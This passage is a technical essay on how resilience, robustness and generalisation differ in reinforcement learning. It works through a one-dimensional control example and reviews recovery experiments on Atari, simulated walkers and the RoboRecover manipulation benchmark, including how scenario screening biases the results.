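A paper about resilience may not test recovery. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) defines resilience as the smallest number of perturbations that an attacker needs to cause the greatest possible loss of return. It defines robustness as the greatest loss that an attacker can cause with a limited number of perturbations.

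Behzadan and Hsu tested both measures on CartPole, a simple task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The agent earns a point per step, up to 500, and the episode ends if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. An attacker needed on average 6.95 perturbations to lower the score of a policy trained with the DQN algorithm by about 490 points. It needed 7.72 for a PPO policy and 8.71 for an A2C policy, so Behzadan and Hsu rank the A2C policy as the most resilient. None of the policies had a chance to recover, because the episode ended once the pole tipped too far. In Li and colleagues' terms, both measures concern robustness.

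The same is true of an experiment that Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026) report in *EpiFlow* under the heading "Resilience to External Perturbations". They added random noise to a policy's actions, at 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the largest permitted action, and measured reward and safety violations while the noise continued. In the text, they call the property robustness.

Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, are interested in changes that persist, such as new roadblocks for a fleet of taxis. Their definition compares performance U in the original environment M with performance in a changed environment M′:

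U(M′) ≥ C_K · U(M), for every M′ within distance K of M

K limits the size of the change, and C_K is the fraction of the original performance that the group must keep. If C_K is 0.8 and the taxis normally earn 1,000 a day, they must earn at least 800 after any change within that limit. A different starting state counts as a change, as do changes to the transitions and the rewards.

Unlike J_resilience, this definition includes a comparison with a baseline. But Keren and colleagues point out that a group can count as highly resilient even if it does nothing useful in either environment, so they suggest considering the measure together with the group's actual performance.

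In other work, the policy recovers rather than the state of the system. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who secretly alters the training environment, for instance its friction, so that the agent learns a bad policy. In their remedy, many agents contribute during training to a shared model of how their environments work. Before deployment, the poisoned agent uses a few interactions to adapt this model to its real environment. It then repairs its policy by training on trajectories the model generates. In a simulated grid world, good performance returned within two episodes of interaction. For the fallen robot, this would mean retraining it to walk, whereas J_resilience measures whether its existing policy can get it up.

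Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, cite Holling but use "resilient" in yet another sense. Their agent must maximise reward within constraints, such as a budget or a safety limit, that may be impossible to satisfy. They call their method "resilient" because it relaxes the constraints, with a penalty for doing so, much as an ecosystem adapts to disruption by changing how it operates.

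## Whether resilience is only generalisation from different starting states

Li and colleagues treat resilience as a special kind of generalisation. A sceptic could go further and say that we don't need a separate concept of resilience, because recovering from a fall is just succeeding from an unusual starting state. On this view, an engineer could simply widen the range of starting postures to include lying on the floor.

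### The reductive argument

The sceptic can argue as follows:

1. A generalisation test scores a policy by the average of V(s) over its test starts.
2. If discounting restarts once the disturbance has ended, J_resilience is the average of V(s) over the perturbed states, whose distribution is ρᵤ.
3. Under the Markov assumption, V(s) is the same whether the simulator placed the robot in state s or a cable threw it there.
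4. Both scores therefore average the same function with different weights, so resilience is generalisation to another distribution of starting states.

Some mathematical measures of resilience already fit this argument. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) compares measures for systems that follow a differential equation. Several use the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a system eventually settles into a given mode of operation, such as a steady gait. Basin stability is the probability that a randomly drawn starting point lies in the basin. The minimal critical shock is the distance from normal operation to the nearest possible starting point outside the basin. Both measures consider only where a shock leaves the system, regardless of its cause.

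Reinforcement-learning researchers, like the sceptic, often use the word "generalisation" for resilience. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, say that an agent that has mastered a task should reach its goal from any "controllable" state, and they call this a form of generalisation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, use "out-of-trajectory generalisation" for coping with unfamiliar paths through a familiar environment, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites the relay experiments as evidence that agents have trouble with this. Liu and colleagues use the word even for a recovery benchmark, which restores recorded failures of a robot arm and shifts the loose objects by up to 2 centimetres along each horizontal axis to test "local generalization" around each failure.

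### On-policy, reachable and recoverable states

Witty and colleagues give the sceptic a more detailed framework. They divide the valid states of an environment into three sets, according to how a trained agent could get there from its ordinary starts:

- On-policy states, as before, are those that the agent's own policy visits.
- Off-policy states are those that only some other policy would visit.
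- Unreachable states are those that no policy visits with more than a negligible probability.

They call good performance in these sets repetition, interpolation and extrapolation respectively, and count all three as generalisation. An agent performs well if it accurately predicts its return and achieves close to the best possible return. An agent in a state where no return is possible can therefore perform well by correctly predicting that it will get none.

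Witty and colleagues illustrate the partition with a grid world in which the agent moves one column to the right at every step, either straight ahead or diagonally. It always starts from the same square, so it can never get to the upper left corner. But if someone placed it there, it could still reach the goal.

That corner is unreachable but recoverable. A state is reachable if some policy could get to it from the starting states, and recoverable if some policy could get from it to the goal. A state can also be reachable but unrecoverable, as when a robot has walked off a cliff.

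Lan and colleagues define a controllable state as one that lies on some high-return trajectory with at least a set number of steps left. They find such states by recording the best episodes of other well-trained agents. This method misses some recoverable states. Their walking tasks end when the robot falls, so a robot on the floor never counts as controllable, even if its motors could lift it.

### A worked example

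A system whose state is a single number makes these sets easy to calculate. Let x be how far a robot leans from upright, in arbitrary units, and let u be the corrective force that its policy chooses at each step:

x′ = 1.1x + u, with |u| ≤ 1

Without any force, the lean grows by 10 per cent per step. The robot has recovered once |x| is at most 1.

The limit on u determines which states are recoverable. If x is positive, the strongest correction gives x′ = 1.1x − 1, which is smaller than x only when x is below 10. The same reasoning applies to negative x, so a state is recoverable when |x| < 10.

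Suppose all training episodes start in [−1, 1], and the learned policy uses u = −0.3x there. Then x′ = 0.8x, so the lean shrinks by a fifth at each step and the robot never leaves that range. Outside the range, the policy still applies a force of size 0.3. For x above 1 this gives x′ = 1.1x − 0.3, which is smaller than x only when x is below 3. The policy therefore recovers from any state with |x| < 3.

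The on-policy states all lie in [−1, 1], but every value of x is reachable, because another policy could push the robot outwards. The table shows results for tests that draw their starting states uniformly from wider ranges.

| Range of first states | Recoverable by some policy | Recovered by the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 100% | 100% |
| [−2, 2] | 100% | 100% |
| [−4, 4] | 100% | 75% |
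| [−12, 12] | 83% | 25% |

Suppose the last row represents a shock that leaves the robot anywhere in [−12, 12]. The policy recovers from 25 per cent of these states, or 30 per cent of the recoverable ones. A better policy would also have recovered from another 58 per cent, and no policy could have recovered from the remaining 17 per cent. An engineer who had tested the policy only out to 2, twice the training range, would have seen no failures.

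Control engineers have long distinguished between the states from which a given controller recovers and the states from which recovery is possible. *Ball on a beam* (2010) points out that when a motor's strength is limited, any controller's basin of attraction lies within the "controllability domain", the set of states from which some permitted control succeeds. The paper designs a controller whose basin fills this domain. *Power System Supplementary Damping Controllers in the Presence of Saturation* (2017) makes a similar comparison for an existing controller in a power system. In the example, the controllability domain is |x| < 10 and the learned policy's basin is |x| < 3.

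The learned policy can also recover very slowly. From x = 2.9 it takes 32 steps to bring the lean down to 1, whereas full force takes 3. From x = 2.99 it takes 56. This fits a general pattern that Morr and colleagues describe, in which recovery time often grows without limit as the starting point approaches the edge of the basin.

Slow recovery matters when shocks repeat. Suppose each shock adds 2 to the lean. The policy recovers from a single shock, which moves the lean from 0 to 2. If a second shock comes within the next seven steps, it pushes the lean past 3 and the robot never recovers. If it comes at the eighth step or later, the robot recovers again. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) therefore recommends measures of basin size for shocks far enough apart that the system can return between them. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) shows that when shocks are rare enough,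 basin stability and shock frequency are sufficient to calculate the chance that the system eventually leaves its basin.

Robustness can be calculated separately. Suppose a constant push w acts at every step, so that x′ = 1.1x + u + w. Under the learned policy, the lean settles at x = 5w if it stays within [−1, 1]. The policy withstands a push of 0.15, which holds the lean at 0.75, but under a push of 0.25 the lean passes 1 and keeps growing.

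If the robot starts upright and the push of 0.25 stops after 24 steps, the lean is about 2.98 and the policy recovers. If the push stops after 25 steps, the lean is about 3.23 and the policy fails, although full force could save the robot even if the push lasted 38 steps. The policy's weakness during the push therefore affects how hard the resulting state is to recover from.

### What a score from ordinary starts guarantees

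If resilience is an average of the same V(s), one might hope to infer it from a good score on ordinary starts. There is a simple limit on how far two such averages can differ. Suppose every return lies between 0 and Vmax. For any two distributions of starting states P and Q:

|average of V under P − average of V under Q| ≤ Vmax × TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of states. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It also equals the share of probability that has to move between states to turn P into Q. Moving this share can change the average by at most Vmax times TV.

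In the worked example, success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so Vmax is 1. A uniform distribution over [−2, 2] puts half its probability in [−1, 1], and its distance from the training distribution is 0.5. A perfect score on [−1, 1] therefore guarantees at least 50 per cent on [−2, 2]. The same calculation gives minimums of 25 per cent on [−4, 4] and 8 per cent on [−12, 12]. The learned policy scores higher on these three ranges, at 100, 75 and 25 per cent. But a policy that had a perfect score on [−1, 1] and applied no force outside it would score exactly the guaranteed minimum on each range.

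The bound gives no guarantee when the two distributions do not overlap. Upright starts within three degrees of vertical have no states in common with postures on the floor, so a walker that performs perfectly from those starts could score anything from 0 to Vmax from the floor. The bound also does not account for how close the states are, so it gives no guarantee for shocks that land between 1.01 and 1.5, even though the learned policy recovers from all of them. A guarantee based on closeness would need V to change gradually from state to state, but in this example V drops from 1 to 0 at |x| = 3.

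Optimality from the ordinary starting distribution ρ₀ doesn't guarantee recovery either, because an optimal policy can act arbitrarily in states that it never visits. For example, three policies all use u = −0.3x in [−1, 1] but apply a force of 0, 0.3 or 1 outside that interval. They behave identically from the training starts, but after shocks that move the state to a uniformly random point in [−12, 12], they recover from 8, 25 and 83 per cent of states respectively.

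*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar difference between agents trained in a version of Four Rooms. Those that explored for longer learned to act optimally in a larger share of the reachable states, although the agents' returns in training were almost the same.

A policy that is optimal in every reachable state has a much stronger guarantee. The same paper points out that an agent cannot leave the reachable set by acting, so such a policy remains optimal from any reachable test start. It will handle any disturbance that ends in a reachable state as well as any policy could, though it cannot save a robot whose lean has passed 10.

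This guarantee covers a large class of disturbances. When a faulty sensor misleads a policy, the policy takes actions that another policy could have taken with a working sensor. The same is true of a faulty actuator, as long as the policy could have commanded its movements. Both kinds of fault therefore leave the system in reachable states, and this applies to 12 of the 13 disturbances that Li and colleagues tested. Only their changes to the environment could put a team in a state that no policy could reach under ordinary conditions.

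In practice, no one can train a large neural network to act optimally in every reachable state. Weltevrede and colleagues add that learning to act well off the optimal path is wasted effort for the training task alone, and may use up some of the network's capacity. An engineer who wants this guarantee therefore has to aim for it explicitly.

### Who chooses the distribution

Resilience tests can depend on a designer's choices, which blurs one proposed distinction between the starting states in a generalisation test, which a designer chooses, and perturbed states, which arise in the world. Basin stability depends on a probability distribution of shocks that, as *Resilience of dynamical systems* notes, the researcher chooses in advance. In the worked example, the learned policy scores 25 per cent if shocks spread the state over [−12, 12] but 75 per cent if they spread it over [−4, 4]. The recovery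 benchmark of Liu and colleagues combines the two sources, since the robot's mistakes produce the failures and the designers decide how far to shift the objects.

The choice also makes no difference to what the policy can do. Suppose the engineer sees the robot trip, records its posture on the floor and adds it to the simulator's resets. The state now comes from the designer's list, but if the policy hasn't changed, the robot is just as likely to get up from it as before.

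The difference between varied starting states and unknown perturbed states is what the tester knows. A designer can only sample from a range that somebody thought of, and may leave out the states that matter most. This is a good reason to collect perturbed states from real or simulated accidents, but it does not make resilience a separate ability.

### Whether training covers it

Perturbed states also tend to be rarer in training than ordinary starts. For reachable states, this is a matter of degree, since a policy may have visited a certain posture thousands of times, once in an early episode, or never. Witty and colleagues point out that an evaluator without access to the training episodes may not know which off-policy states the agent has already seen.

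Exploration from the training starts cannot cover unreachable states, but the distinction between reachable and unreachable states does not separate resilience from generalisation. Weltevrede and colleagues tested generalisation in Four Rooms with doorways and goals in new places, which made every test state unreachable. A robot stumbling after a perturbation, however, is often in a state that some less capable policy would have reached without one.

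Coverage also reveals a flaw in the sceptic's conclusion. Witty and colleagues imagine a grid-world agent that keeps a table with one value for each pair of state and action. With enough exploration, it could learn the best action in every reachable state and so recover from any disturbance that left it in one of them. Yet most observers would not say that it generalises, because its table has no information about states it has not visited. Weltevrede and colleagues similarly doubt whether "generalization" is the best word for good performance from reachable starts, since a policy that had memorised the whole reachable set would score perfectly.

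Resilience therefore does not require a state that is new to the agent, because it depends on what happens after a disturbance, whereas generalisation depends on how the test states relate to the training data. If a robot has practised getting up from exactly the posture the cable leaves it in, it is resilient there, but its recovery is not evidence that it generalises.

### Whether it depends on the policy

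The initial-state distribution ρ₀ differs in kind from the distribution of perturbed states, because ρ₀ is the same for every policy, whereas each policy partly determines its own perturbed states. The sceptic's second step uses a single symbol, ρᵤ, for a distribution that changes with the policy.

The difference can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a fast and a slow walking policy trip on the same cable, and each trip ends in either a stumble or a fall:

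| | Trips that end in a fall | Recovery after a fall | Recovery after a stumble | Overall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 80% | 90% | 100% | 92% |
| Slow policy | 10% | 80% | 95% | 93.5% |

The fast policy is better at recovering from both falls and stumbles, but its overall score is lower because it falls more often. If both policies faced the same mixture of falls and stumbles, the fast policy would score higher overall.

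Testers can remove this dependence by recording a set of perturbed states and starting every policy from them. The sceptic's argument then works, at least for policies without memory, but the test no longer measures how often each policy would recover in operation. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) face a related problem with robots that switch to a separate recovery controller whenever they leave a safe region. During training, they can observe how often a robot leaves the region when using both controllers, but not how often it would leave under the main policy alone.

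As the sceptic might point out, the disturbance can formally be part of the starting state. In a contextual MDP, the context could include a schedule such as "a cable catches the left foot at step 40 and lets go at step 43". Every episode would then start from a fixed distribution that no policy could influence. But the engineer wanted to measure resilience, and the return would cover the whole episode, including the time before and during the snag, so it would mix resilience with ordinary performance and robustness. The policy also could not observe the schedule, so its first observation would be the same as at the start of any other walk.

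### Whether the state is recoverable

Designers usually screen the starting states they choose, as Kowshik and colleagues did with their object placements. No one screens the states that accidents produce, so a resilience test is more likely to include states from which recovery is impossible.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the physics and the limits of the motors, not on the policy being tested. In the worked example, each state is either recoverable or not, with the boundary at |x| = 10. If transitions are stochastic, recoverability is a matter of degree, because even the best policy may succeed from a state only some of the time.

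Recoverability doesn't distinguish resilience from generalisation. A test of generalisation can accidentally include starting states from which no policy could succeed, and most light shoves leave a robot in a state from which it can recover. Both kinds of test therefore need a way to separate failures of the policy from impossible tasks. Lan and colleagues use only states from which another agent did well. Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on some of their altered conditions to find out what score was possible.

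### Whether the agent's memory fits the state

The sceptic's third step assumes that V depends only on the physical state. This is true of a policy that reacts only to the current state, but a policy with memory may act differently in the same physical state, depending on what it has observed before.

Suau and colleagues demonstrate the problem in the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals is correct. The signal never appears again, but the agent can remember past observations. The agent gains 1 point at the correct goal and loses 1 point at the wrong one. It also loses 0.1 points for each step.

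After training, the agent goes up whenever the signal is green and down whenever it is purple, then takes the shortest path to the goal. The agent can now tell from its position which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the policy's behaviour creates the correlation between position and goal.

Agents trained with PPO were tested in a version of the maze with ice in the middle, which made them slip from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. Their average return dropped because they could no longer choose the correct goal. An agent that sees green and slips onto the lower path tends to head for the purple goal.

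A start-state test could not have found this fault. An agent placed directly on the lower path would never have seen a signal, so no policy could reliably choose the correct goal. The agent that slipped to the same point in the maze had seen the signal and could have succeeded by remembering it.

Resetting an agent's memory can also make a test too easy. Suppose a faulty sensor gives a drone false readings for two seconds. The readings stay in the drone's memory after the fault ends and may mislead it for some time. A tester who starts a new episode from the drone's position and clears its memory removes this difficulty. Weltevrede and colleagues clear the memory on purpose in Explore-Go, a training method in which the agent explores for a while and then treats the state it reaches as a new starting state.

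The sceptic can repair the argument by including the policy's memory in the state, so that V depends on both the environment's state and the memory. This works for a single policy, but the meaning of the numbers in a recurrent network's memory depends on how that network was trained, so a tester cannot copy them from one policy to another. The nearest substitute is to show both policies the same sequence of observations before they take over.

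Interrupting an episode is fundamentally different from starting one only if the policy has memory. Without memory, testing recovery from any fixed set of perturbed states reduces to testing the policy with those states as starting states. This shows only that the two tests average the same function. Good performance on those states is evidence of generalisation only if the policy has not already trained on them.

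### Hard cases

Suppose the designer shoves a robot at random throughout training, and it learns to stay up. It is better to call the robot resilient to those shoves, even though Li and colleagues describe resilience as recovery under unknown perturbations, which might seem to exclude familiar ones. Otherwise, a robot could lose its resilience by practising recovery. Testing it with the same shoves reveals little about generalisation, but if it also recovers from shoves twice as hard, that is evidence of both resilience and generalisation.

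A shock can leave the agent in a familiar state. In the worked example, a light knock might move the lean from 0.2 to 0.7. The policy recovers, but it would have done the same from an ordinary start at 0.7, so the engineer learns almost nothing from the trial. A tester should therefore report how far the perturbed states are from the on-policy ones. If the agent has memory, this comparison has to include the history. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent knows both the upper and lower paths well, but it fails because it has never been on the lower path after seeing a green signal.

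An agent may have to take over from a human in mid-task. Witty and colleagues suggest passing control back and forth between an agent and a person, and Lan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that takes over from a human driver on the road. The car may be in an excellent position that the system would never have chosen itself. Lan and colleagues found that even simulated walkers trained with the same algorithm visited almost entirely different states, because each one balanced in its own posture.

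If the human was driving normally before the handover, there is no lost performance to regain. The handover tests generalisation to off-policy states, even though the procedure is the same as in a recovery test. If the human lets go of the wheel because the car is skidding, the handover tests resilience if the skid is over, or robustness if the car is still on the ice.

Suppose someone picks up the agent in Witty and colleagues' grid world and puts it down in the upper left corner, which no policy could reach from the usual starting square. The agent can still reach the goal from there, so doing so after this disturbance counts as resilience. If the agent always trained from the usual square, it has never practised in that corner and can choose well there only by generalising or by luck. The sceptic's description of resilience as only generalisation from different starting states fits this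 case best.

Even here, the agent may not have to generalise for long. The corner is unreachable, but a few moves to the right can bring the agent back to squares it knows from training, where its ordinary policy is enough. In Four Rooms, by contrast, a doorway in a new place stays there, so every state until the end of the episode is one the agent could not have met in training.

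## Whether success from ordinary starts predicts recovery

Experiments since 2018 show that a policy can recover from perturbed states far less often than it succeeds from ordinary starts. Policies that do poorly from ordinary starts also tend to recover less often than those that do well, but among policies that do well, success from ordinary starts is a poor predictor of recovery.

### An Atari game with altered positions, 2018

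Witty and colleagues used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player moves around a grid of line segments and earns points the first time it crosses each one. The episode ends when the player touches one of five enemies. Every game begins from the same position, so an agent can do well without practising much beyond its usual route.

They trained agents with a version of the DQN algorithm and then tested them from four kinds of unusual state:

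- **Random actions.** The agent played for between 100 and 900 steps, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then resumed normal play.
- **Human play.** Four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over partway through a sample of these games.
- **Other agents.** The agent took over partway through games played by agents with a different network or training procedure.
- **Edited boards.** Before the game began, the researchers removed enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already crossed, or moved the player.

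The random actions are the closest of these to a resilience test, because they act like a brief actuator fault. The edited boards are unusual starting states that no policy could have reached in training.

The agent did worst on two kinds of edited board, those with segments already crossed and those with the player in a new place. It mostly stood still, and often lost without crossing any segments. In one example, marking one segment as crossed cut the agent's reward by a factor of ten, even though this left less of the level to complete. Agents trained on these boards scored 77 and 90 per cent of what the original agent scored on the ordinary board, so the edited boards were not especially hard.

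The agent's score from the usual start rose clearly during training, but earlier versions of the agent did slightly better in the altered states. The fully trained agent also overestimated its future reward in every kind of altered state, although its estimates in ordinary play were about right on average.

Amidar is a single game with a single starting position, so training on it is extremely narrow. Still, the agent coped better with the random actions and takeovers than with the edited boards, so a mid-game disturbance is not always harder than an altered start.

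### Taking over from another walking robot, 2023

Lan and colleagues ran a similar takeover test on simulated walkers. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms in each of four environments, 160 in all. Each agent then took control in mid-stride from the other agents in its environment. The researchers used only states from the better half of each agent's episodes and counted a takeover as a failure if the robot fell soon afterwards.

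The table gives failure rates for three of the algorithms. In each cell, the left figure is how often agents failed when continuing their own episodes, and the right figure is how often they failed after taking over from another agent trained with the same algorithm.

| Environment | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 70.1% |
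| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% | 0.9% → 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% |

The ranking of the algorithms reverses on Walker2d, where PPO agents never failed in their own episodes but failed most often after a takeover. The differences in the left-hand figures are tiny, though, so the reversal is stronger evidence of a limit in the ordinary test than of a weakness in PPO. When every agent passes nearly every time, the test cannot distinguish agents that have learned to balance from those that have learned only one gait.

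Results also varied widely between agents trained with the same algorithm. On Humanoid, the SAC agents had an average failure rate of 38.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points, although they differed only in their random seed.

The exception is Ant, whose agents rarely failed in either test, probably because a four-legged robot is hard to knock over. A good score from ordinary starts is a safer guide to recovery in environments where mistakes rarely lead to failure.

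Lan and colleagues also tested a variant of PPO that trains agents to withstand small, misleading errors in their observations. On Humanoid, these agents failed in 0.1 per cent of their own episodes but in 77.0 per cent of takeovers from each other. Training against observation errors therefore did not teach them to continue reliably from an unfamiliar posture.

The robot was walking well at each takeover, so these are tests of generalisation. A state after a real stumble could be easier or harder to handle. Lan and colleagues later cut the failure rates of SAC agents by starting some training episodes from states in the agents' own past, so the failures were not inevitable.

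### The same change at the start and in mid-episode

Lan and colleagues changed both the state and when the agent took control. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, isolated the effect of timing. They trained a simulated robot arm to put a lid on a box or a peg in a hole, giving it only an observation of the finished task, without rewards or demonstrations. They then tested it by moving the lid or peg up to 5 centimetres along each axis, either at the start of the episode or during it (at step 20 for the lid and step 50 for the peg).

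The policies handled changes at the start well and mid-episode changes somewhat less well. A rival method, which trained on goals of varying difficulty, did worse in three of the four combinations of task and timing. The range of displacements was the same at both times, but by step 50 the arm may already be approaching the peg, and it has less time left to finish.

A change made during an episode is sometimes easier for a policy to handle than one made before it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports tests of 17 robot policies on eight tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before an episode and 20 made during one. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time when the object that was to receive the item moved before the episode, and 29.2 per cent when it moved during the episode. With changes to the camera, it succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time when the change came before the episode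 and 60.8 per cent when it came during the episode.

A likely explanation is that a camera change at the start affects the whole episode, while a later one lets the policy complete part of the task normally. A receiver that moves late may instead invalidate a plan the arm is already carrying out. Some of these changes also persist until the end of the episode, so the results mix recovery with robustness.

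### How RoboRecover tests recovery

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its benchmark contains 2,000 recovery scenarios, half in RoboTwin and half in LIBERO, two suites of simulated manipulation tasks. Each suite has 800 scenarios for training and 200 for testing. A scenario consists of a task, its original instruction and a recorded sequence of actions that leads from the usual start to a state that requires recovery.

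The researchers built the scenarios in four steps:

1. They collected episodes with deviations from three sources. "Natural" deviations come from failed attempts by four robot policies. For "action-perturbed" ones, the researchers added random errors to the arm's movements during the first 150 steps of an attempt. For "human-constructed" ones, an operator steered the arm into difficulty and then completed the task, which proved that recovery was possible.
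2. Three annotators chose the moment at which each episode went off course. In natural and action-perturbed episodes, they rejected any moment after which the policy got back on track by itself. They also labelled the stage to resume (approach, contact, move or place) and the type of deviation (wrong target, wrong pose, lost progress or a changed scene).
3. Four reference policies attempted each scenario five times. The researchers kept it only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded.
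4. They replayed the recorded actions and checked that the robot's hand and the objects ended up within 2 millimetres of their original positions.

In a test, the simulator resets the task and replays the actions, then the policy takes over with the full number of steps available. Every policy therefore starts from the same perturbed states, and the third step of the procedure removes any from which no reference policy recovered. However, the policy starts with an empty history, so the test cannot detect problems caused by its memory of the accident.

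RoboTwin's test set contains only natural deviations. The LIBERO test set has 42 natural, 127 action-perturbed and 31 human-constructed scenarios.

### The scores

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested six policies on each platform. Most are vision-language-action models, but LingBot-VA, Fast-WAM and Cosmos-Policy are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will develop. The table gives success rates with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

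| Platform and policy | Ordinary starts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **RoboTwin** | | |
| LingBot-VA | 83.75% (78.7–88.3) | 59.50% (52.5–66.7) |
| Fast-WAM | 81.00% (75.0–86.6) | 49.33% (42.1–56.5) |
| LingBot-VLA | 64.33% (57.6–70.7) | 43.20% (36.6–49.6) |
| X-VLA | 54.33% (47.6–60.9) | 49.83% (43.3–56.4) |
| SmolVLA | 42.67% (37.1–48.1) | 33.03% (27.7–38.7) |
| π0.5 | 34.50% (29.8–39.3) | 32.60% (27.5–37.8) |
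| **LIBERO** | | |
| UnifoLM | 98.83% (97.8–99.7) | 48.00% (41.6–54.6) |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% (96.5–99.0) | 52.10% (45.7–58.4) |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% (94.5–98.7) | 54.00% (47.8–60.1) |
| π0.5 | 94.17% (91.5–96.5) | 64.40% (59.2–69.5) |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% (88.3–94.7) | 46.80% (40.9–52.7) |
| π0 | 85.17% (81.2–89.0) | 37.80% (32.7–43.2) |

All twelve recovery rates are lower than the matching rates from ordinary starts, although the differences for X-VLA and π0.5 on RoboTwin are within the margin of error. On LIBERO, the top four policies from ordinary starts rank in the opposite order on recovery.

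The clearest reversal is between UnifoLM and π0.5. UnifoLM is 4.7 points better from ordinary starts (interval 2.3 to 7.5), and π0.5 is 16.4 points better at recovery (9.1 to 23.8). Cosmos-Policy also does better than π0.5 from ordinary starts and worse at recovery, and both intervals exclude zero. In each of the other four reversals on LIBERO, at least one of the two differences could be due to chance. These intervals don't account for the number of comparisons, so one or two apparent differences may be false.

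Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that π0.5 recovers well because it trained on varied data and breaks tasks into subtasks, which may help it judge how much of a task is already done. This is only a guess, because the policies differ in many other ways.

### What the screening does to the size of the drop

Part of the fall from 98.83 to 48.00 per cent comes from how the researchers chose the scenarios. They discarded every deviation that the reference policies nearly always recovered from, but did not screen the ordinary starts this way.

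Suppose a policy gets into 1,000 awkward states. It always recovers from 700, recovers half the time from 200, and never recovers from the other 100. Its overall recovery rate is 80 per cent. If the reference policies behave the same way, the screening keeps only the 200 intermediate states, and the policy scores 50 per cent on the benchmark.

On LIBERO, the four reference policies average 92 per cent from ordinary starts and 49 per cent at recovery. On RoboTwin, they average 49 and 40 per cent. Their ordinary scores differ by 43 points between the platforms, but their recovery scores differ by only 10, as one would expect if screening pushes recovery rates towards the middle. Policies with higher ordinary scores would then show larger drops at recovery.

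The 48 per cent is therefore UnifoLM's chance of recovering from mishaps that were neither easy nor hopeless for four particular policies, not from a typical mishap. Comparisons between policies are safer because all of them attempted the same scenarios. Even these comparisons may depend on the screening, since UnifoLM and π0.5 were reference policies for LIBERO while Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM were not.

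### Policies that face their own failures

Natural scenarios create another bias because each one comes from an episode in which a policy got into trouble and failed to recover. A policy tested on scenarios from its own failures is retrying what it already failed to do. The table groups recovery rates on RoboTwin by the policy whose failure produced the scenario, with each policy's rate on its own failures in bold.

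| Source of the failure (scenarios) | X-VLA | LingBot-VLA | SmolVLA | π0.5 | Fast-WAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA (24) | **17.8%** | 42.2% | 58.1% | 47.8% | 40.3% | 54.2% |
| LingBot-VLA (37) | 59.1% | **19.8%** | 48.8% | 50.1% | 54.1% | 70.3% |
| SmolVLA (83) | 43.2% | 57.7% | **17.3%** | 32.1% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| π0.5 (56) | 67.3% | 37.6% | 35.2% | **15.2%** | 32.1% | 53.6% |

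Each policy recovers from its own failures 15 to 20 per cent of the time, and from other policies' failures far more often. Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that many failures are due to the policy rather than the situation. This is surely right, since another policy could often finish the task from the same state. But the low figures do not show that policies are especially bad at the states they tend to visit, because the researchers left out every difficult state from which the source policy had recovered.

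This bias lowers the total scores of the four source policies, some more than others. SmolVLA produced 83 of the 200 test scenarios, while Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA produced none. The table below shows the effect of excluding each policy's own failures from its score.

| RoboTwin policy | Ordinary starts | Recovery, all scenarios | Recovery, without its own failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 83.8% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
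| Fast-WAM | 81.0% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| LingBot-VLA | 64.3% | 43.2% | 48.5% |
| X-VLA | 54.3% | 49.8% | 54.2% |
| SmolVLA | 42.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| π0.5 | 34.5% | 32.6% | 39.4% |

The policies keep the same order at recovery, but for three of them the drop disappears. SmolVLA and π0.5 now do slightly better from other policies' failures than from ordinary starts. This correction probably goes too far, because it also removes the tasks on which each policy tends to fail, while the ordinary scores still include them. The true recovery scores for these policies probably lie between the two recovery columns.

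This bias cannot explain why π0.5 overtakes UnifoLM on LIBERO. Only 17 of the 200 scenarios came from failures of either policy, and 12 of those were failures of π0.5, so the bias mainly disadvantages π0.5.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also calculated the success rate from choosing the best of the six policies for each scenario after seeing the results. It was 95.63 per cent on RoboTwin and 91.80 per cent on LIBERO, far higher than any single policy achieved. These figures exaggerate the benefit of choosing between policies, because a policy can come out best in a scenario by luck. Still, at least one policy succeeded at least once in every scenario except one on LIBERO, so nearly all of the perturbed states were recoverable.

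### Differences between stages of a task

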